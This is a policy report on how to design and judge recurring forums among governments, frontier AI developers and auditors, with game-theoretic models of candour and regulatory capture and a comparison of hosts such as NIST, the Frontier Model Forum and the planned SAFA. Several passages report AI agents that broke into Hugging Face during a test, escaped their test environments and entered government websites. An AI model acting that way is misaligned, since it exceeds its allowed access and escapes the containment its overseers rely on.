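# Recurring dialogue among governments, AI developers and auditors: how to set it up, run it and judge it

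## Who meets, what they know, and how these forums came about

In AI governance, recurring dialogue means that governments, the companies that build the most advanced AI models and the organisations that check those companies' safety claims meet repeatedly under agreed rules. Most of the standing bodies for this dialogue date from 2023 or later, and several took shape only in the autumn of 2026. Their forms vary considerably. A European regulator chairs one, companies run another for themselves, and a third links government testing bodies across countries. In this report, a forum is any such arrangement, and its host is the body that convenes it, provides its secretariat and keeps its records.

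The usual argument for these meetings is that no party can manage the risks alone. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that six governments and ten companies backed that November, states that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". Those who attend a meeting about cooperation can be expected to endorse it, so the statement is weak evidence. Better evidence is what each party knows and what it cannot find out by itself.

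### The parties and their knowledge

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. There are few of them, and most of those mentioned repeatedly below are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google with its laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. A developer knows how it trained a model, how the model behaved in unpublished tests, what has gone wrong internally, and what it plans to release and when. It also knows how much work went into a safety claim, whether months of testing or a hurried week. It knows much less about what its rivals have seen in their own models.

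It matters whether the government officials who attend can compel developers to act. A regulator can legally demand information and punish a refusal. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them, and it usually depends on the developers' consent. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Commerce Department. Australia plans to keep the two functions separate. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes a plan in which a new regulator would enforce mandatory duties on frontier developers and the country's safety institute would supply technical expertise. Australia has yet to publish a draft law or decide which models it would cover. In the European Union, the regulator is the AI Office, the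 European Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task.

Governments know things about threats that companies do not, including what hostile states are attempting, how exposed public systems are, and which details of a weapon are dangerous. They also decide what they will treat as a breach of the rules. A meeting on 3 December 2026 between a White House task force and six AI companies gives a small example of how governments and companies exchange knowledge. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the participants repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

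Auditors and evaluators are the remaining party. An auditor is an organisation outside the developer that checks the developer's safety and security claims against evidence, including evidence that is not public. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and may do so without auditing the company. An evaluator could run thousands of tests on a model without learning who inside the company can copy it. METR, an American research non-profit, is a well-known evaluator, and government safety institutes do the same kind of work. Auditors and evaluators that work with several developers can compare one company's evidence with another's, which no developer can do. The weakness of both is that the developer decides what they see, unless a law provides otherwise.

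Economists use the term information asymmetry for a dealing in which one side knows something important that the other cannot easily discover. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic did not submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute for testing before release, which a legal commentary on Mondaq calls a first for a major model. British testing is voluntary, so the institute could not require it. Anthropic had its own test results, but the institute had no pre-release results to compare them with. Such a gap protects a company whose results are bad but hurts one whose results are good, because outsiders have little reason to take its word.

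### How recurring dialogue differs from its neighbours

Governments and developers already deal with each other at summits, through public consultations and in inspections. A recurring dialogue overlaps with all of these but combines three features that they don't: the same parties return, they accept rules on matters such as attendance and confidentiality, and they can refer back to what somebody said last time. If a company tells a forum in March that a safeguard will be ready by summer, the same people can ask about it in September.

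Summits produce promises more easily than follow-up. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to attack their own models in tests to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a civil society tracker that found after the deadline that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Other groups might have scored the firms differently. No standing meeting existed where someone could present this outside count to the ten firms that had not fully met the commitments and ask for a new date. ITU sees the summits becoming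 a more structured, recurring series, but a new government hosts each one and sets its own agenda.

In a public consultation, officials invite comments from anyone, then they or their appointees decide. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI models to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, began this way. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts attendance at the online opening session at nearly 1,000. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which carries the drafters' own account, reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation and 354 and 336 responses to surveys on the first and second drafts. The drafters also ran working groups and separate workshops for providers, so parts of the process came close to dialogue. But no company will discuss an unpublished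 test failure in front of a thousand people, and the process ended once the drafters finished the text.

In an inspection, by contrast, the regulator chooses the questions, the company must answer, and a bad answer can cost it money. Companies therefore have lawyers answer the inspector's questions, and they seldom volunteer a worry they have only half worked out. Dialogue is supposed to let them raise such worries. How freely they do so depends partly on whether the officials they are talking to can also open an investigation. In Brussels, the AI Office both conducts the dialogue and can investigate.

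### From 2023 to the end of 2026

Companies acted first, in July 2023, when Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. In its founding statement, the Forum promised to establish an advisory board, a charter and an executive board, and to consult governments and civil society on how to work with it. It described itself as one vehicle for discussion between organisations. That November, the British government hosted governments, companies and civil society at Bletchley Park for the first global AI safety summit.

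The Seoul commitments followed in 2024, and in the same year governments began to link their safety institutes in an international network. American and Chinese experts also held a series of "Track 2" meetings, according to ITU, including one in Thailand in 2024. The participants worked through crisis scenarios in simulations and tabletop exercises. Track 2 talks bring together academics, former officials and others who do not speak for a government, so they can speak more freely than serving officials but cannot commit a government to anything.

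Europe created the first forum chaired by a regulator. After the Commission published the finished Code on 10 July 2025, the companies that signed it set up the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep their application of the Code consistent. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Many of the 21 are small firms not covered by the safety chapter, which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

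In July 2026, during a test, a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, records that in September Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, and that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites in Australia and the United States.

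In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. He asked for embedded evaluators (outside evaluators with permanent access to the developers, comparable to an employee's), coordination among developers on safety standards, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, arguing that developers already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace. His objection also applies to forums, because if he is right the parties have less to coordinate.

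New bodies and declarations followed within weeks. At the end of September six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a continuation of self-regulation. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October. At the 3 December meeting, the task force and the companies agreed that the companies would have an internal safety team and an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. These dates give the next meeting something definite to check. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges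 from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one.

Britain's contribution began in September, when King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. About two months of negotiation produced ten principles in December. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences, drafted them. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the principles, and notes that the principles' legal force is unclear.

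France had meanwhile gathered about fifty participants on 9 November for the meeting that issued the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone among those who took part, along with the US treasury secretary. None of those four countries appears among the six governments that BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names as signatories, and Google and Meta had not signed either. The text remains open to newcomers. (The Dutch government published it as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a small trap for anyone who counts initiatives by their titles.)

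The incidents probably brought forward plans that already existed. The Paris meeting continued contacts that political leaders and company heads had made at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also proposed an industry standards body in July, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports a planned start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

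The table shows the main arrangements as of early December 2026. The Paris and Dumfries House initiatives count as forums only provisionally because it is not yet clear whether the same parties will keep returning.

| Forum | Host | Members | Frequency | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The member companies | Founders: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft; xAI was outside it in July 2026 | Standing body since 2023 | Issue briefs and technical reports |
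| Global AI summits | A different government each time | Governments, companies, civil society | Roughly yearly since November 2023 | Declarations and company pledges |
| International network of safety institutes | The member institutes | Government testing bodies | Standing network since 2024 | Results of joint tests |
| Signatory Taskforce | AI Office | Companies that signed the Code of Practice | Four meetings by July 2026 | Rules of procedure and list of members |
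| White House task force and accord companies | White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, and xAI (SpaceX on the December list) | Signing in September 2026, follow-up on 3 December | Accord, and a statement with deadlines |
| Paris Call | French presidency | Six governments and ten companies at first signing | One meeting, November 2026 | Declaration; a public store of non-sensitive test results is promised |
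| Dumfries House process | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation | Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft | Meeting in September 2026, then negotiation until December | Ten principles |

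## Deciding whether repeated meetings are worth holding

Governments and companies in a forum are expected to share information that could be used against them. A developer that admits to a failed safety test gives its regulator a reason to investigate and its rivals something to use against it with customers. A government that describes the attacks it fears also reveals how much it knows. At a single meeting, both do best by saying little. If they expect to meet again, each can withhold information later if the other withholds it now, and that prospect can make sharing worthwhile.

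### The arithmetic of candour

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties gains by letting the other down, but both lose if both do it. Suppose a developer and a regulator meet, and each decides whether to be candid or to conceal. The table gives the payoff to one of them in a single round, in arbitrary units.

| | The other party is candid | The other party conceals |
|---|---|---|
| This party is candid | 3 | 0 |
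| This party conceals | 5 | 1 |

Each side scores more by concealing, whatever the other does: 5 rather than 3 if the other is candid, and 1 rather than 0 if the other conceals. If they meet only once, both therefore conceal and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had been candid.

Now let them meet indefinitely. Each stays candid until the other conceals, and from then on conceals for good. Let d be the weight that a party puts on the next round compared with this one. Candour in every round is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A party that conceals gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Candour holds if

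3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5.

The political scientist John Scholz applied this game to regulators and firms in 1984. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) report in *Tripartism* that he treated d as the ordinary discount on future benefits multiplied by the perceived chance of another round. If the discount factor is 0.95 and a forum has a 0.8 chance of surviving to its next meeting, d is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and candour holds. If the chance of survival drops to 0.5, d is 0.475 and candour fails, even with the same people and rules.

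A forum needs a secure mandate because companies have less reason to be candid if they think it may end. They will judge its prospects from signs such as whether it has funding beyond the current year and whether the opposition party would keep it. A known final meeting does more damage than uncertainty about whether the forum will continue. Nobody has a reason to be candid at the last meeting, so nobody loses anything by holding back at the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. A host whose mandate expires on a fixed date should renew it well before then.

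So far the other side has noticed every concealment. That is a generous assumption when the secret is a test result that nobody outside the company has seen. Let q be the chance that the others detect a concealment before the next meeting. If they miss it, they go on being candid. Concealing once now brings 5, followed by 1 a round with probability q or 3 a round with probability 1 − q, and candour holds if

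3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d[q + 3(1 − q)]/(1 − d).

This simplifies to d ≥ 1/(1 + q). When detection is certain (q = 1), the minimum d is again 0.5. When q = 0.25, it rises to 0.8, so the forum with d = 0.76, which met the earlier requirement, now falls short.

The host could make candour sustainable in this forum by raising its chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.85, or the chance of detecting concealment from 0.25 to about 0.32. But if the others would detect concealment less than about 5 per cent of the time, candour can't be sustained at this discount factor even in a forum that is certain to survive. Auditors matter because they can raise the chance of detection, q. They don't need the power to punish anyone, but they do need permission to tell the other parties what they found, because an auditor who may report only to the company doesn't raise q.

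### Where real forums break the model

Nobody has measured these payoffs for an AI forum, so the thresholds are useful for comparing designs but unreliable for predicting behaviour. The model also makes assumptions that do not hold in real forums.

The calculation assumes that payoffs stay constant, but a company about to release its most important model may gain far more than usual by hiding a bad result. If the gain from concealing doubles from 5 to 10, the requirement is 7/9, or about 0.78, even when concealment is certain to be detected. The forum at 0.76 again falls short, probably at the meeting where candour would have been most useful.

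The game also has only two players. In a forum with six developers, a government that stops sharing information after one of them conceals something also punishes the five that did nothing wrong. If the government keeps sharing, the guilty company loses little. Expelling that company is a more precise punishment, but the remaining members can then no longer see what it is doing.

A developer that makes an honest mistake in a test and finds it three months late looks much like one that hid the flaw, so under permanent retaliation a single misunderstanding ends the forum. Tit-for-tat, in which each party copies what the other did last time, is more forgiving. But it lets a party conceal once, accept a payoff of 0 in the next round and then return to good standing. To deter this, the payoff from cooperating in both rounds, 3 + 3d, must be at least the 5 from concealing, so d must be at least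 two thirds. The forum with d = 0.76 still meets this condition if the others always notice concealment.

In the model, both sides have the same temptation to break a cooperative arrangement, but Ayres and Braithwaite suspect that many agencies would gain nothing by doing so. Only the company would then need to be deterred, which would make candour easier. That seems right for a safety institute with no enforcement powers, but it is less convincing for a regulator that could use what it has just heard to open an investigation.

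Even when every condition holds, repeated meetings make candour possible but do not guarantee it. Two parties who have settled into polite concealment have no reason to change, since whoever speaks candidly first gets a payoff of 0.

### How cooperation turns into capture

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in 1971, when he argued that industries obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Even without bribes, an official may favor companies because she hopes for a job in the industry, depends on them for technical explanations, or likes the people she has met every month for two years.

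Cooperation and capture arise under much the same conditions, which makes it difficult for a forum to encourage one without the other. Ayres and Braithwaite list the usual remedies for capture: limiting officials' discretion, making one agency responsible for several industries, and rotating staff. All of these also inhibit cooperation. For example, if an official leaves after a year, her replacement won't remember what each company promised.

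Their model represents capture as a weight, w, that the official puts on the company's payoff, with 1 − w on her own agency's. In the game above, if the company conceals, retaliating raises the agency's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the company's from 5 to 1. The official's net gain at that meeting is (1 − w) − 4w, or 1 − 5w, which is zero when w = 0.2. An official who gives the company's interests a fifth of the weight therefore gains nothing at that meeting by retaliating.

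Ayres and Braithwaite nevertheless conclude that some capture is desirable. An official who cares somewhat about the company is less tempted to betray it after it has been candid, and both sides benefit if she remains willing to punish concealment. With the payoffs used here, sympathy alone can't produce that combination, because her temptation to betray a candid company disappears only at w = 0.4, well above the value at which she stops being willing to retaliate. Ayres and Braithwaite say social disapproval of officials who give in is one thing that can keep retaliation worthwhile, but officials face that disapproval only if somebody is watching them.

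### Responsive regulation and tripartism

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) turned this analysis into advice for regulators. A regulator should begin with persuasion, punish a company that takes advantage of this, and relax once the company complies. It should display its sanctions as a pyramid, with mild, frequent measures at the base and severe, rare ones at the top. A second pyramid ranks whole regulatory strategies in the same way. Its middle levels include enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state steps in if the firm fails to enforce them. They argue that the further a regulator can visibly escalate, the less often it will need to do so.

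The advice assumes that a real sanction is available as a last resort. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, acknowledges that "big sticks are expensive" and require a lot of the state. The AI Office can investigate the companies it talks to, but the White House accord has no known penalty for missing its deadlines. If the theory is right, discussion at the accord meetings will become less candid once a company has missed a deadline without being penalized.

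Tripartism is a proposed answer to regulatory capture. The regulator brings a public interest group into its negotiations with the industry, and the group can act for itself if the regulator becomes too lenient, for instance by bringing its own prosecution. The group doesn't have to attend everything. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, where one of tripartism's two proponents had worked, had the resources for only about 50 standard-setting committees at a time. It declined some other seats "for the time being" and asked for draft standards and minutes. The standards body knew that the federation could join later and cause trouble, so it warned the federation when a committee was likely to need a consumer representative. A small civil society group could do the same with an AI forum if it received the papers and had a right to join.

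*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* raises the most serious objection, which is that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. A public interest group has its own donors and ambitions, and a company can court it as it would court an official. An obvious example is a charity funded by people who made their fortunes at a developer. Somebody must also choose the group, and those left out will challenge that person's right to decide. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting voters decide through party platforms, or giving each citizen a voucher to assign to a group, but neither looks practical for a forum that has to meet next spring. They also described their case for tripartism as "purely theoretical" and called for others to test where it holds. Their case is best taken as a good reason to have an independent watcher, but it provides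 little proof that any particular watcher will stay independent.

### Epistemic communities

Officials who don't understand a problem may not know what their interests are, whereas game theory takes each party's interests as given. Haas (1992) examines this situation in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expertise in international politics. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

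The process usually starts with uncertainty, often after a shock. Officials turn to the experts, who explain causes, rule some options out and help governments identify their interests. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their views can outlast the crisis. Governments that listen to the same expert community become more likely to choose compatible policies.

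Haas distinguishes such a community from a lobby because its members would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their beliefs about causes, while a lobby would carry on. He cites company scientists who stood by their findings on the ozone layer against their employer's immediate economic needs. A convenor should want the same behaviour from a developer's safety staff, which is a reason to invite them as well as the policy team.

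The theory applies only when experts broadly agree and politicians are unsure. Haas notes that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. But experts don't have to agree completely. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that the American community behind nuclear arms control was several factions with common ground against their rivals. AI developers may similarly agree on how to contain a model during a test, even while Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about whether the industry should slow down.

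Shared knowledge doesn't always lead to cooperation. Haas mentions international commodity agreements, where governments concluded from new knowledge that they would gain nothing jointly, and the effort to coordinate collapsed. These expert communities also don't need a standing forum, since they can grow through journals, conferences and joint research. Anyone who only wants a shared understanding of a technical problem might do better to fund research on it.

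The most important objection here, which Haas accepts, is that experts can agree and still be wrong. If the company scientists, officials and evaluators in a forum all trained in the same few laboratories, they could easily agree on something false, and the officials would have no way to tell. Research on the theory is also more limited than its popularity suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time.

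### Experimentalist governance

*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, working paper 2007, journal article 2008) describes how the European Union made rules when even the experts didn't know the answer. Member states and EU institutions agree on a broad goal and on measures of progress. National bodies pursue the goal in their own ways, then report their results and defend them to peers who tried something else. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and procedures based on what they learned.

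The goal can be quite open, as it was in EU water law. A directive of 2000 required "good status" for water by 2015 but left much of the method for measuring it to be worked out during implementation. National water directors set up a forum, which was not part of the directive, to work on the method together.

Accountability usually means checking conduct against a rule, but in these meetings the rule is still changing, so participants instead have to give their peers a good explanation for their choices. Sabel and Zeitlin think this arrangement can arise where policymakers recognise that they don't know how to reach their goals and where no single party can impose its own solution. AI safety easily meets the first condition. Power may not be spread widely enough to meet the second, since a developer can end an argument about its model by declining to share the model.

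Sabel and Zeitlin warn that without some sanction, participants in peer review may go through the motions or manipulate what they report. Their remedy is the penalty default, an outcome that every party dislikes more than a compromise. The idea comes from contract law. If a seller is liable only for losses it could have foreseen, a buyer with an unusual risk has a reason to mention it before signing.

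Their example is the Florence Forum on electricity, created in 1998. Twice a year it brought together national regulators, ministries, grid operators, consumer groups and academics, with smaller working groups in between. When talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use competition law. Its powers to propose laws and to make detailed rules under existing ones also pushed the parties to cooperate. Those powers worked especially well on charges for sending electricity across borders, where the parties feared what the Commission might impose.

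Critics reply that the parties agreed because of the Commission's power. They argue that people bargain "in the shadow of hierarchy" because they know the state will decide if they don't. Sabel and Zeitlin answer that the Commission had no workable solution to impose. Competition law deals with single cases after the event and could not have produced detailed rules for a power grid, and new legislation would have left gaps as the technology changed. They are probably right about electricity, but their answer raises another problem, because companies may not believe that a government will impose a rule that would be bad for everybody, including itself.

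It is also uncertain how widely the model applies. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, sees it as valuable where EU institutions lack clear authority and member states won't accept a single policy. That seems to fit the international network of safety institutes better than the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers over the companies. Rhodes, in *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, notes much disagreement about how common the model is even inside the EU. Sabel and Zeitlin themselves said that the evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of whether it works.

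### A forum or something else

If officials can already write down what they want and would recognise a breach, they should ask for a legal duty, such as a requirement to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. Discussing the requirement every quarter instead gives companies repeated chances to renegotiate it and gives opponents of a law a reason to wait for the next meeting.

An inspection is better than repeated meetings when a company's files already contain the answer and the company has a great deal to gain by hiding it. For example, a government may need to know whether a model due for release next week failed a dangerous-capability test. The company is unlikely to value good relations next year more than the launch, and an inspector with legal powers doesn't depend on its goodwill.

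A single consultation suits a government that needs many views once, on matters that aren't secret. The opening consultation on the EU's Code of Practice drew far more submissions than any group could discuss in a meeting. A single consultation is also the honest choice for an official who doubts her task force will survive the next election. She can ask the companies a narrow question without requesting secrets she can't promise to protect.

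Repeated meetings are worth holding when nobody yet knows the right rule, each party has part of the knowledge needed to find it, and the right rule keeps changing. Before inviting anyone, the convenor should know who will pay for the meetings in two years, who could discover that a participant had hidden something, and what consequences participants would face if the talks failed. If the convenor lacks decent answers, participants will probably attend but not speak candidly.

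The same event often calls for more than one kind of response. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was a job for an investigator to establish what the agents did and when OpenAI knew. A forum is better suited to working out how any developer should isolate its agents during a test, because several companies have now had models escape and none has seen all the evidence.

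## Choosing who hosts the forum and who pays

The host calls the meetings, keeps the records and follows up on what participants promised. A regulator can compel answers, but companies will be careful about what they admit to it. They may be more at ease with a charity, which can't make them attend. Secure funding also matters, because participants hold back when they expect a forum to close. Governments, companies, think tanks and the United Nations have all hosted AI forums, which differ mainly in how much power the host has over members and what happens when the people in charge change.

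### A government consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It created a consortium alongside the US AI Safety Institute so that companies, universities and other organisations could advise on how to measure AI safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium had about 200 members at its launch in 2024 and about 280 later.

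Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't give the partner money, so members cover their own costs. This lets governments gather a lot of expertise cheaply. But NIST is not a regulator, unlike the AI Office that chairs the EU's Signatory Taskforce, and it can't fine a member that withholds a worrying test result.

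In May 2026 NIST dropped the words "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and widened its purpose. The NIST AI Consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its aims include promoting American-developed AI. It has six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", which are preliminary standards that NIST submits to the private bodies that adopt standards in the United States. Another builds a tool kit for assessing risks, and a third lists the gaps in the science of evaluation. A fourth works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on weaknesses of language models, such as leaks of sensitive information. A fifth designs templates for documenting models and data. The sixth covers chemical and biological security. NIST says it is "restarting" this group from the old consortium, so work on one of the gravest risks had evidently stopped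 at some point.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST requires them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It admits new members with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis. This is reasonable for a large research programme but would be a poor way to choose members for a forum where a few companies are supposed to discuss their failures.

FedScoop also makes the more damaging criticism that NIST has not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. American law lets a laboratory withhold certain results of joint research for up to five years, but that doesn't explain why the public can't see a list of meetings and topics. The members may have done useful work, but outsiders can't see, use or cite it, and they wouldn't know if it stopped.

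Records matter even more when managers leave quickly. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed safety institute, and Arvind Raman replaced him (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). A company that had explained a delicate problem to Fall in May would have had to decide in August whether to explain it again to Raman.

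The consortium has nevertheless outlasted a change of president, which many government initiatives do not, although its purpose changed more than its contracts and membership did. A convenor who wants a government host could reduce the risk of such a change by writing the subject of the talks into the contract that members sign, so that a new minister has to renegotiate it openly, and by publishing a short record after every meeting.

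### An industry association

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't depend on an election, because its member companies run and finance it. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit with its own staff. Chris Meserole came from the Brookings Institution to become its first executive director in late 2023. Staff and members run workstreams on topics such as biological risk, cyber risk and companies' frameworks for managing severe risks. They also hold workshops with outside experts and publish some of the conclusions as issue briefs. Separately, the Forum and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million in October 2023 to pay independent researchers. Members have since agreed terms for sharing information about threats and weaknesses.

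A forum with a permanent staff paid from membership fees has two advantages over a summit. The staff can keep a technical project going while governments change their minds, and employees of rival companies who work on the same test method for a year get used to asking each other questions.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised an advisory board that would "help guide its strategy and priorities" (*Our purpose*), which leaves the decisions to the member companies. The Forum has no known power to fine a member, and a threat of expulsion would worry a company only if it valued membership highly. The Forum suits subjects on which members want the same thing, such as a reliable test for whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen. It is poorly suited to ruling that a member released a model too early, because its members fund it.

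Three of the four founders seem to have reached a similar view. According to 李, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body with stronger powers of execution and possibly a direct part in testing. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was unconvinced, telling reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation. If an existing association has failed because its members won't accept each other's judgement, a new one with the same members will have the same problem unless someone else can compel them.

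### A self-regulatory organisation

In a self-regulatory organisation, an industry sets rules for its own members and enforces them, with or without state supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled his July proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules, inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them.

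FINRA can do this because of the laws that govern it. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong, so an expelled firm can't simply carry on without it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after publishing them for comment. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also punish FINRA if it neglects its job. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

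A case from the 1990s shows why this supervision is needed. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. After an investigation, the SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to police its market. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and separated its regulatory arm from the market.

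That correction was possible because prices were public, so two academics could spot the pattern from outside, and because a federal agency had the authority to act on it. An AI self-regulator would begin without comparable public data, since most test results stay inside the company. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would also lack a federal agency with the authority to act.

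Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies' first choice was federal oversight. Hassabis had asked for a body backed by the US government. A draft executive order for federal oversight did not win enough support in the administration. According to 李, the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went further. Government supervision could therefore still come later.

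The table compares FINRA with SAFA as the companies were planning it in the autumn of 2026.

| | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | No legal duty to join; terms undecided |
| Rules | SEC must approve most changes | No approval by a public body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeal to the SEC and courts | Not set out |
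| Money | Mainly fees from member firms | Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry |
| Check on the body itself | SEC can inspect and punish it | None planned |

SAFA does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026. Most of the detail comes from The Information's September article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. Later accounts differ on how far the founders had got. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, to be chief executive. 李 describes a longer list of names under discussion, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and adds that nobody had formally contacted some of them. OpenAI has confirmed the talks, so the project's existence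 is well supported, but the details could easily change.

Under the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what companies must do to honour their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, so they will probably choose them before SAFA can certify any.

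The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models. CAISI already does some testing, but ETV Bharat reports doubts in the industry about whether the agency has enough money and technical expertise. Some in the working group wanted SAFA to add its own tests to CAISI's, but nobody had worked out how to divide the work. Two testers could catch more faults than one, but a developer could then quote whichever result it prefers, unless the testers agree in advance to publish both.

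The candidates for scientific adviser could have conflicts of interest. 李 names Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Barnes could end up advising on standards for work that METR itself does, and Christiano would have links to a member company, the government tester and the self-regulator at once. Few people have the necessary expertise, so such overlaps are hard to avoid, and the host needs a written rule on when an adviser must withdraw from a discussion.

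Without legal powers, SAFA could still have some influence. It could publish the name of a company that broke its rules or withdraw an auditor's certificate. If governments and large customers made certification a condition of buying a model, a withdrawal would cost a developer money. But the founders would have to be careful about agreements to delay products, because American antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Government supervision has helped protect financial bodies from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to the exchange's fixed commission rates because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. SAFA couldn't rely on that argument if no agency supervised it.

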